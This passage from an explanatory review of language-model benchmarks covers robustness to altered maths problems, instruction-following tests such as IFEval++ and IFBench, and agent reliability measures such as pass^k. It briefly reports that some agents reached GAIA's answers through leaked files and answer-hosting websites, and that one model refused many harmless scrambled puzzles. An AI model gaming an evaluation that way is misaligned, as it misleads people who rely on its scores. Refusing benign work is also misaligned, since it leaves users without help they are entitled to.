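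Results on logic puzzles are similar. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to puzzles that take four steps of deduction. Most of the open models it tested kept about the same accuracy with 32 extra rules, and several still solved every puzzle with 128, but the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64.

Irrelevant details also lower accuracy in Bangla. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that adding two such details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20% on school mathematics. *DAGGER* (2026) found that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points on Bangla word problems with distracting details, while writing about five times as much text as ordinary models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was unaffected in Golsefid's English test, so resistance to distraction in one language evidently doesn't guarantee it in another, although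 the problems and the added details differed too.

### Harder mathematics and newer models

Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, avoided the trouble with larger numbers by keeping every number and answer the same. They took 130 competition-style problems and had Claude and Gemini models write four new versions of each, with different names, settings and letters for the unknowns. They checked the versions by hand and tested 34 models.

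Twenty-eight of the models did worse on the new versions. The largest drop was 11.5 points, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-5's score fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, a difference of one problem in 130, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score did not drop.

Flaws in the new versions may explain part of even these small drops. In one original problem, two dog walkers have 16 and 12 dogs, and the second may transfer x dogs to the first. In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions, Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob may give y signed copies to Alice. The official answer is still 5, but a transferred dog adds to the first walker's total, while a signed copy doesn't add to Alice's first editions. Read literally, the new version has the answer 8, so a careful solver would be marked wrong. Kirtane and colleagues chose this style of rewriting after testing it on a single problem, apparently this one,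 which o1-mini solved five times out of five in the original and never in the new version.

Tests of models from the past year or so mostly find small effects. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems from GSM-Symbolic. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the altered problems, and 1.8% of the problems "broke." If that means the model solved 18 original problems but failed the altered versions, it must have done the reverse on about 5 others. Having the model write programs did not make it more robust.

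Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that when a model fails a problem whose numbers have been changed, the error could be in its logic or its arithmetic. They instead scrambled the text of problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and told the models how to unscramble it. Some versions reversed the words, and others alternated words from two problems. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, and open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

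This removes one confound but adds another, since unscrambling the problem is an extra task. Golikov and colleagues also counted a reply as wrong if it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, so some of the open models may have run out of tokens before finishing. The frontier models' results are more useful, because those models kept solving the problems in a form they are unlikely to have seen in training.

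### Multiple choice with the right answer removed

A tester can change the options in a multiple-choice exam without changing the questions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them. All six models tested did worse on the modified versions of those 68 questions than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29.

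A model that reasons could still do worse on the altered version, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it should do equally well because the clinical reasoning is the same in both. Someone who recognises the right treatment in the original can choose it without a firm view on the other options, but in the altered version they have to reject every remaining option. If they judge each of three wrong options correctly 95% of the time, independently, they will reject all three only 86% of the time.

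Medical questions also often ask for the best or most likely answer. When "none of the others" replaces that answer, the second best may look acceptable, and the correct choice then depends on how bad an answer must be to count as wrong. The 32 questions that did not pass the clinician's check suggest that the replacement often produces flawed questions.

This added difficulty could easily explain DeepSeek-R1's loss of six questions. Llama's loss of 26 is harder to explain that way, and Llama probably did depend on recognising familiar answers, since it did so much worse without them. Settling how much of the drop is due to difficulty would require giving both versions to doctors, which Bedi and colleagues did not do.

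A cruder test hides the question and shows only the answer options. Random guessing among four options gets about 25% right, so a model that does much better must be using clues in the options or remembering the item. Such a score is good evidence of a flaw in the benchmark but weaker evidence about the model, which may well use the question when it is shown.

### Memory, arithmetic or reasoning

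Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models score higher on the original problems because of contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in their training data. Contamination can have this effect, as Xiao and Cheng found with a model trained on GSM8K's test items. The clearest sign would be a model that gives the old answer to a problem with new numbers.

The results of Kirtane and colleagues can be used to check whether memorization caused the drops. Half of their problems came from MATH, a benchmark that developers have used for years, and half from other past competitions. If models had memorized MATH and this caused the drops, accuracy should have fallen more on the MATH problems. Instead, averaged over the 34 models, it fell by 1.4 points on those and by 3.5 points on the others. This check is rough, because the other problems were harder, which left more room for answers to change,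 and they were also public, so models may have seen them too.

Arithmetic is easier to isolate, because a program can do it instead of the model. Under the original format, phi-2 lost 20 points on the GSM-Symbolic variants. When Długosz and colleagues had it write a simple Python program to do the calculation, it scored 63.0% on the original problems and 66.6% on the variants. Phi-2 could evidently set up the new problems about as well as the old ones, so the largest drop in the re-evaluation came mostly from calculation errors.

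A model that subtracts the small kiwis is treating a number as something to calculate with, whatever the sentence means. Neither memory of a particular question nor poor arithmetic explains this error, and it is the best evidence in this group of tests that a model can score high and still reason poorly. Newer models make this mistake much less often in English.

A related weakness appears when the change should alter the answer. Golsefid rewrote some of the 100 problems so that they could not be answered. All four models usually objected when essential information was missing (92% to 95% of the time). When the problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise tended to calculate a number. The prompt asked for a numerical answer, which may have encouraged this. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, also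 graded these replies with no human check. But o4-mini had solved 98% of the unchanged problems, and its high score did not show how rarely it would object to an impossible premise.

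## Tests of instruction-following

Users put conditions on replies, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a required format. A model can solve a problem while ignoring these conditions, so testing whether it can still find the answer after the problem is changed doesn't show whether it follows them.

### How IFEval marks a reply

IFEval uses 25 types of checkable instruction. Some specify a number of words, sentences or paragraphs, some require or forbid particular words, and others ask for a reply in capital letters or in JSON, a common data format. Zhou and colleagues added one to three of these instructions to each base prompt, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and then edited the prompts by hand.

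Strict marking checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Loose marking checks eight versions, made by keeping or removing the bold and italic symbols, the first line and the last line in every combination, and passes the reply if any version passes. A reply can then pass despite opening with "Sure, here it is:", but so can some replies that break the instruction. For example, a 410-word reply to a request for at most 400 words passes if its first line is ten words long. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

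For GPT-4 in 2023, marking replies loosely instead of strictly raised the share of prompts passed by only 2.4 points. A prompt passes only if the reply meets every instruction in it. Counting individual instructions instead of whole prompts made a larger difference, raising GPT-4's score under strict marking by 6.7 points.

Neither method checks whether the reply is good. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, still uses strict and loose marking but gives zero to a reply that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language.

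### Ten versions of each request

By 2025 the best models scored close to full marks on IFEval. Dong and colleagues suspected that these scores overstated how reliably the models followed instructions. In a pilot test, they took 48 IFEval prompts that set a word count and varied the count from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, using "at least", "at most" or "around". Qwen3-8B's results changed sharply between neighbouring lengths. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures, even though the task becomes, if anything, slightly easier. "Around" was the hardest wording. The larger Qwen3-32B's results were also unstable.

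They then built IFEval++, which adds nine new prompts to the original for each of IFEval's 541 items. Three reword the original. Three add a distractor, an extra instruction that the marking program does not check, such as a request for a blank line between paragraphs. The last three change the condition, for example by altering the number of words. If a condition has nothing to adjust, such as a requirement for JSON output, the new prompt calls for it indirectly in a different setting.

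A language model wrote the new prompts, and GPT-5-mini checked them for faults. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the marking program's code so that it could catch prompts whose wording didn't match what the program checked. When they deliberately put errors into 3,000 prompts, it caught 2,997 of them. They also repaired some of IFEval's own prompts. One required the letter "o" at least six times, while the program required fewer than six. Another required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas while avoiding commas.

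In a test of 46 models under strict marking, GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions of only 78.4% of the items. This relative fall of 18.3% was the smallest of any model. The largest was 61.8%, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Most models did best on the rewordings. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings on 90.4% of items, compared with 88.7% for the altered conditions and 86.5% for the distractors.

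Dong and colleagues also point to Gemma-3-27B, which ranked 17th among the 26 open models on IFEval but 7th when all ten versions had to pass. The change in rank makes the difference look larger than it is, because scores were close together on both measures. The models in 7th to 17th place on IFEval scored between 87.6% and 84.3%, and those in 2nd to 8th place on the stricter measure scored between 63.4% and 61.2%, a range of about one standard error. Still, Gemma drew level on the stricter measure with a model that had been four points ahead of it on IFEval.

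### What the 78.4% means

GPT-5 passed all ten versions of 78.4% of the items. If it had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, that figure would be 66%, so its failures must cluster on certain items. If it did as well on the new prompts as on the originals, it failed about 220 of the 5,410 prompts. Those failures affected 117 items, compared with about 185 if they had been scattered at random. If the new prompts were harder, GPT-5 failed more prompts than this and the clustering was even stronger.

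A perfectly predictable model with the same accuracy would have scored 95.9% on the strict measure. GPT-5 is therefore between the two extremes, slightly closer to the erratic one. Users can learn which kinds of request it tends to get wrong, but other failures will be hard to predict.

Dong and colleagues ran four open models ten times on each original IFEval prompt. The repeated runs show how much reliability a model loses even when the prompt stays the same.

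| Model | IFEval accuracy | Same prompt passes ten times | Ten different prompts all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

For the three Qwen models, repeating the same prompt produced more than half of the total fall, so changes to the prompt don't explain all of it. The split is approximate because the repeated runs used random word choice and the test with different prompts did not.

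Difficulty is another possible cause. The pilot test showed that asking for "around 450" words instead of "at least 400" turns an easy condition into a hard one. A model that passes the first and fails the second may be consistent but not good enough at the harder task. Difficulty can't explain much for GPT-5, which passed both the original and one altered prompt on 93.7% of items. Its accuracy on that set of altered prompts was therefore at least 93.7%, no more than 2.2 points below its score on the originals. For Qwen3-0.6B, the same reasoning allows a gap of up to 11.4 points, so difficulty could matter much more.

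Faulty prompts are harder to rule out. Dong and colleagues argue that most items must be sound because GPT-5 passed 78.4% of them in all ten versions. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the other 21.6% are sound. One bad prompt is enough to fail an item, so if 1% of the new prompts were faulty and spread evenly, about 9% of items would contain at least one. The checker was excellent at catching errors that a model had introduced on purpose, but these may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

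### Three attempts at a remedy

Dong and colleagues first tried to predict which prompts a model would follow, so that a service could choose a better wording. Asking the model how confident it was did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.55 for Qwen3-8B. Measuring how familiar the prompt was to the model worked no better. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity just before it began to answer reached an AUROC of 0.76, which is useful but far from dependable.

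The second attempt was to train Qwen2.5-7B further. Training on general instructions slightly lowered its reliability, but training on prompts made from IFEval items in the same way as the test prompts raised the share of items it passed in all ten versions from about 35% to above 45%. Dong and colleagues removed only exact duplicates of the test prompts from the training set, so this gain may not carry over to other kinds of instruction.

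Lastly, they gave models more computation. Higher reasoning effort usually helped, especially with GPT-5-mini. Generating several replies and keeping one that passed helped more. With three replies per prompt, Qwen3-4B did better than Llama-3.3-70B did with one. In effect, this method requires only one of three attempts to succeed instead of every attempt. It works only when a program can recognise a good reply, so it is a sensible remedy for a company that needs valid JSON but won't help with an instruction to be tactful.

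Adding a general direction to follow instructions carefully did not improve results, and some directions that gave the model a persona made them worse.

### Scores by type of instruction

Dong and colleagues also broke down the results of six models by type of instruction, and the table shows some of the results for two of them. The published figures must be averages over all ten versions, because some of them, such as 99.6%, would be impossible with only a few dozen items of each type.

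| Instruction | GPT-5, average | GPT-5, all ten pass | Qwen3-32B, average | Qwen3-32B, all ten pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include a title | 99.5% | 97.3% | 98.4% | 89.2% |
| Number of words | 96.0% | 88.0% | 83.1% | 40.0% |
| Frequency of a letter | 97.0% | 87.9% | 62.1% | 39.4% |
| JSON | 88.8% | 52.9% | 92.4% | 58.8% |
| All capitals | 80.4% | 44.0% | 69.2% | 12.0% |

GPT-5 is much better than Qwen3-32B at counting words and letters, and the overall scores understate this difference. Both models have trouble writing entirely in capitals. A company that needs word limits or text in capitals would learn a lot from this table.

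The JSON row is more suspicious. The percentages imply 17 items, and each of the six models, from Llama-3.3-70B to GPT-5, failed between six and eight of them at least once. Models that differ so much elsewhere are unlikely to have almost the same weakness here. Prompts that called for JSON only indirectly, or distractors that clashed with it, could produce this pattern. A list of the items each model failed would help identify the cause.

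IFEval's 25 types of instruction are also a narrow sample of what people ask for. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a set of 300 prompts from real users with 58 new types of instruction attached. One instruction asks for two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, though models with only 2 billion parameters were already scoring above 80% on IFEval. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis still lists IFBench among its tests on its page *All evaluations*.

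Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of instruction. The gap in scores doesn't prove this, because putting every Nth word in French is plainly harder than avoiding commas. Their training experiments are better evidence. When they trained a model on one range of values, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested it on another, such as 1 to 20, it did consistently worse on IFEval than a model trained on the tested range. If models partly learn the particular numbers in their training, they plausibly learn the particular types of instruction too.

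IFBench's overall score also hides wide differences. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family scored 25.5% overall, but 45.3% on counting instructions and 7.0% on word manipulation. Further training on checkable instructions raised its overall score to 44.6% and its word manipulation score to 48.1%. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%.

The training also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices and required certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. The over-trained model just kept repeating the keywords in bold, so its score for following instructions hid a useless reply. When Pyatkin and colleagues also rewarded general quality during training, the model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, but only 86.1% on IFEval and 30% on IFBench.

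### Does reasoning make models less obedient?

Two papers from May 2025 reported that reasoning makes models worse at following instructions. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added conditions such as "no commas" or a required closing phrase to 420 mathematics problems and tested 23 open reasoning models. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the conditions on only 50.7% of the problems.

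In Fu and colleagues' results, models that solved more problems when no conditions were attached generally also followed conditions more often, with a correlation of about 0.77. This is the opposite of the trade-off they describe, in which models that reason better often comply less. They also note that few replies were both correct and compliant, but weak models would produce few such replies even if correctness and compliance were unrelated. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, solved 36% of the problems with conditions and complied on 22%, so in that case it would do both on only 8%.

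The experiments that compare the same model before and after training are more persuasive. Training Qwen2.5-7B on long worked solutions raised its average mathematics score from 13.6% to 23.1% but lowered its compliance with instructions from 16.0% to 7.9%. For the smaller models, compliance fell by about two points or less, which could be due to chance on 420 problems. All of these models followed instructions poorly even before the training.

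Forcing a small model to reason for longer steadily lowered its compliance with instructions. Repeating the instructions at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Evidently the model could have followed many of the instructions it had ignored, but lost track of them during the long reasoning.

Attending to conditions can also hurt performance on the main task. Most of the 23 models solved fewer problems when conditions were present. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports the same problem more widely and finds that performance fell even when the added conditions were self-evident.

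*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on IFEval itself, with loose marking and single instructions. When told to reason step by step before answering, 13 of them did worse. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Models often added helpful explanations that broke a limit in the instruction, or planned the content but failed to follow a simple rule about capital letters.

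Some strong models' scores also dropped substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86.5% to 79.5%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each lost less than a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored about the same with its built-in thinking (90.2%) as without it (90.6%). DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, but the two also differ in training. Reviewing their drafts against the instructions raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 92.1% and DeepSeek-V3's to 88.3%, both higher than their scores without any reasoning.

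Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, made a cleaner comparison by switching thinking on and off in the same models with the same IFEval prompts. With thinking on, the five Qwen3 models scored 0.6 to 3.5 points lower. Of four Hunyuan models from Tencent, three scored 1.5 to 3.3 points higher and one stayed level. No single model's change is larger than two standard errors, although all five Qwen3 models moved in the same direction.

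The average changes were small, but between 10% and 24% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse. Any small change to a run would cause some of these switches. However, Senthil Kumar also found that thinking helped with instructions that need planning across the whole reply, such as counting or coordinating its parts, but hurt with instructions about exact form, where one stray word or punctuation mark is a failure.

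He sorted the instructions into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the pattern in those models is weak evidence. The four Hunyuan models provide stronger evidence. All of them showed the pattern, gaining 11 to 20 points on planning and losing 5 to 10 points on exact form. Longer answers explain much of the loss. Among Qwen3 answers of similar length in both modes, the loss on exact form was about 2 points instead of 8.5, although this comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most.

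Results for newer open models are also mixed. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, which resemble exact-form instructions. With thinking enabled, Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognising palindromes, and Gemma4-31B performed almost the same on character-level tasks.

This fits the results on IFEval++, where reasoning models were increasingly reliable and GPT-5, a reasoning model, came first. Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because their developers may also have trained them more on following instructions. Llama-3.3-70B also led the open models without built-in reasoning. Varying the reasoning effort within one model is more informative. More effort helped GPT-5-mini and hurt Qwen3-32B, which also lost 2.2 points from thinking in Senthil Kumar's test. A general trade-off between reasoning and instruction-following is therefore unlikely.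 Some models do follow instructions less well when they reason, mostly instructions about exact form, and an average over all 25 instruction types can hide this.

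## Tests that repeat the same task

Repeating an unchanged prompt, as Dong and colleagues did with IFEval, is a cleaner test of reliability than rewording it, because nobody has to judge whether two versions mean the same thing. A wrong answer key also matters less, because it affects every run of an item equally and so doesn't look like inconsistency.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so identical prompts should in principle produce identical replies.

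In practice the replies can still differ. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to rounding in the arithmetic, the number of other requests the server is handling, and the order in which parts of the chip finish their work. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101.

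Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs a huge number of additions, and their order can change with the load on the server. The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, these differences can change which one the software picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice.

Users of reasoning models often can't set the temperature, so testers have to accept the provider's default. Agents can also vary between runs because an agent may word a web search slightly differently, get different pages and follow a different plan from then on. The pages themselves may also have changed since the last run.

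### Customer service and pass^k

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench in 2024 to test language models as customer service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and takes actions such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. Inconsistency between runs is a problem in this setting because an airline should give the same answer to two customers who ask for the same refund in the same circumstances. Yao and colleagues therefore scored agents by pass^k, the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed.

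Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues that found errors in 24 of the original test's 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. An agent could handle such a task properly every time and still be marked wrong every time. This lowers accuracy and pass^k by the same amount, so the drop from accuracy to pass^k is more trustworthy than either figure.

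### Humanity's First Exam

Customer-service tasks are fairly hard, so some failures on them are unsurprising. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for unreliability on questions that most people find easy. Google DeepMind released the benchmark, which has 544 prompts, in November 2026. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

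The prompts form 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four runs each, for a total of 16 correct answers. Kelly and colleagues call this measure family pass^4.

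The test covered 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try, and each solved every family at least once, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on family pass^4. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Astra's score drops from 97.8% to 92.4% when it must get all 16 answers in a family right. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, the score would drop to 70%, so Astra's failures must cluster in certain families.

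These failures need not be occasional lapses. Family pass^4 combines two kinds of failure, since a model fails a family if it slips once in 16 answers or if it gets one of the four prompts wrong every time. If a model gave the same answers on every run, got 97.8% of prompts right, and had its wrong answers scattered at random over the prompts, it would complete about 0.978^4 = 91.5% of families, which is almost exactly Astra's score. The family score alone therefore can't show how much Astra varies between runs. Pass^4 for single prompts, which Kelly and colleagues also compute, is the better measure of that.

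The figures also don't measure how often models fail easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got it wrong at least once in four runs. Each candidate was therefore run 20 times in total. A prompt that every model gets right 98% of the time would have about a one in three chance of being kept, compared with one in fifty at 99.9%. The benchmark thus leaves out most of the easy questions that models answer reliably. Reviewers also required that failing the prompt would look absurd for a leading model.

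People also get some of these questions wrong. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored higher on one attempt. Comparing people with models on family pass^4 would require giving people the same 16 attempts.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. The visual share is high partly because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image. Even so, the figures imply that an image prompt was about twice as likely as a text prompt to get a wrong answer.

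Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This is plausible, since a model that miscounts the mugs in a picture starts reasoning from the wrong number. Most failures on the exam are good evidence that high scores can coexist with unreliable answers, but a misread picture is weak evidence of bad reasoning.

### Twelve measures of reliability

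Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University define an agent's reliability more broadly. They surveyed fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to measure machine reliability, and chose four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way on repeated runs. Robustness is whether its performance holds up when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can detect when it has probably failed, and safety is how much harm its failures cause.

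They divide these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. In the table, p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, c is the confidence the agent states after a task, and y is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it didn't.

| Dimension | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| | Types of action | 1 − average difference between two runs in the mix of actions |
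| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative spread of cost, time and so on |
| Robustness | Faults in tools | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Changed data formats | Accuracy with new formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Reworded instructions | Accuracy with new wording ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
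| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy |
| | Discrimination | AUROC: chance that a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of violations, among tasks with any |

Rabanser and colleagues compute an overall score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources, and the predictability score is the Brier score alone. They leave safety out of the average because it could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does serious damage the rest of the time.

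The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had passed the audit and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web and working with files. Each agent did every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. In further runs, the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time, renamed and reformatted data, or gave one of five rewordings of the instructions.

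Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Most still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the task caused more trouble, though the effect varied widely between models. Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

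The rewordings deserve some caution. GPT-4o wrote them in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations, and a program removed only leftover formatting and very short texts. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a rewording asks for the population of Paris, which leaves the agent only the population to look up.

### Two corrections

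The final version of the study corrects the formula for outcome consistency, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The earlier formula divided the variance between runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, but the two are equal when each result is either 1 or 0. The researchers had also used a version of the variance that is 5/4 as large with five runs, so any disagreement between runs gave a score of 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the program set to zero.

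The old score was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. An agent that succeeded on four of the five runs scored 0 for that task. Under the new formula it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, which is one reason the scores are now higher. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the first version, reported outcome consistency from 0.30 to 0.75. The tracker now lists scores from 0.55 to 0.87.

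The new formula gives somewhat inflated scores with only five runs. A task that an agent solves exactly half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and the score averages 0.2.

The researchers also fixed three leaks that gave agents access to GAIA's answers. A file in a folder open to the agent contained the correct answer, file paths revealed the name of the benchmark, and some agents went directly to websites that host copies of the answers. A missing piece of software had also made agents fail every task with an Excel file. These problems make the accuracy figures from the first version less trustworthy. The trend remained after the corrections, and the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

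### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Outcome consistency is as high for an agent that fails every time as for one that succeeds every time, so very weak agents start with a high score. If an agent's average accuracy is A, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2A − 1)². This minimum is 0.44 for the weakest agent in the tracker, which has an accuracy of 16.7%, and zero for an agent with an accuracy of 50%. An agent that improves from 17% to 50% can easily become less consistent because it now solves some tasks some of the time.

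The tracker's figures are enough to work out pass^2, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), a consistency score of C means that p(1 − p) averages (1 − C)/4. And since p² = p − p(1 − p),

pass^2 ≈ A − (5/4) × (1 − C)/4,

where the factor 5/4 corrects for having only five runs. Dividing pass^2 by A gives the chance that a success will repeat. The table applies this to five of the 15 agents. The last column places each agent between an erratic one of the same accuracy, with the same chance on every task (0), and a perfectly predictable one (1). It is approximate because it pools the two benchmarks.

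| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Two runs both succeed | A success repeats | Erratic (0) to predictable (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 10% | 63% | 0.55 |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 18% | 65% | 0.52 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 36% | 72% | 0.44 |
| 66.5% | 0.69 | 57% | 85% | 0.57 |
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 75% | 95% | 0.76 |

The weakest agent in the table scores almost as well as the strongest on outcome consistency. But after one success, its chance of succeeding again is only 63%, compared with 95% for the strongest. Some of that difference follows automatically from higher accuracy. The last column removes this effect and still shows a modest improvement, with a dip in the middle. This supports the claim that agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

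Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score. Robustness makes up a third, and it had little room to rise because all 15 agents already scored between 0.84 and 0.99. It is fairer to compare how much the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks on each measure. The accuracy shortfall is 83 points for the agent with the lowest overall reliability and 25 points for the agent with the highest, a reduction of 70%. Between the same two agents, the reliability shortfall drops from 0.31 to 0.13, a reduction of 58%. Reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by less than a chart of the raw scores suggests.

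The Brier score has the opposite problem, since it can rise with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at recognizing its own failures. An agent that claimed 90% confidence after every task would score 0.32 if its accuracy were 16.7% and 0.83 if it were 80%. The overall score uses only the Brier score to measure predictability, which accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the bottom and top agents. An outside reviewer on PREreview asked whether the twelve measures are independent. Their total has a correlation of about 0.92 with accuracy across the tracker's 15 agents.

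Discrimination, meaning how well an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures, is more informative and supports the researchers' concern. The most accurate agent in the tracker, at 80.0%, had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. A company could not use that agent's confidence to decide which results a person should check.

### Why small models can look consistent

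Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. In Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, the weakest model completed fewer than a fifth of the families. The difference between the two measures could explain this disagreement by itself.

In a hypothetical test of 100 difficult tasks, a small model always solves 10, never solves 70 and has an even chance on each of the other 20. A large model always solves 50, never solves 10 and has an 80% chance on each of the other 40. The small model's outcome consistency is 0.80, because 80 tasks score 1 and 20 score 0. The large model's is lower, at 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.36 = 0.74. But the large model scores much higher on pass^4, with 50% + 40% × 0.8^4 = 66%, compared with 10% + 20% × 0.5^4 = 11% for the small model.

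Rabanser and colleagues noticed the same effect within GAIA. Some models were more consistent on the harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

Outcome consistency counts repeated failure as consistent, but models rarely fail repeatedly on easy prompts, so it mostly agrees with pass^4 there. If a small model has a 90% chance of answering each prompt correctly and a large one has a 98% chance, outcome consistency is 0.64 for the small model and 0.92 for the large one, and pass^4 is 66% and 92%. Small models should therefore look unreliable on elementary questions by either measure, and look consistent only on tasks that are mostly too hard for them.

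Having more solution paths could still explain some of the variation in the order of an agent's actions. Several weak agents in the tracker ordered their actions more consistently than the most accurate one. This variation matters more to a company that has to audit each step than to one that only needs the refund to be correct.

### Whether reliability simply follows capability

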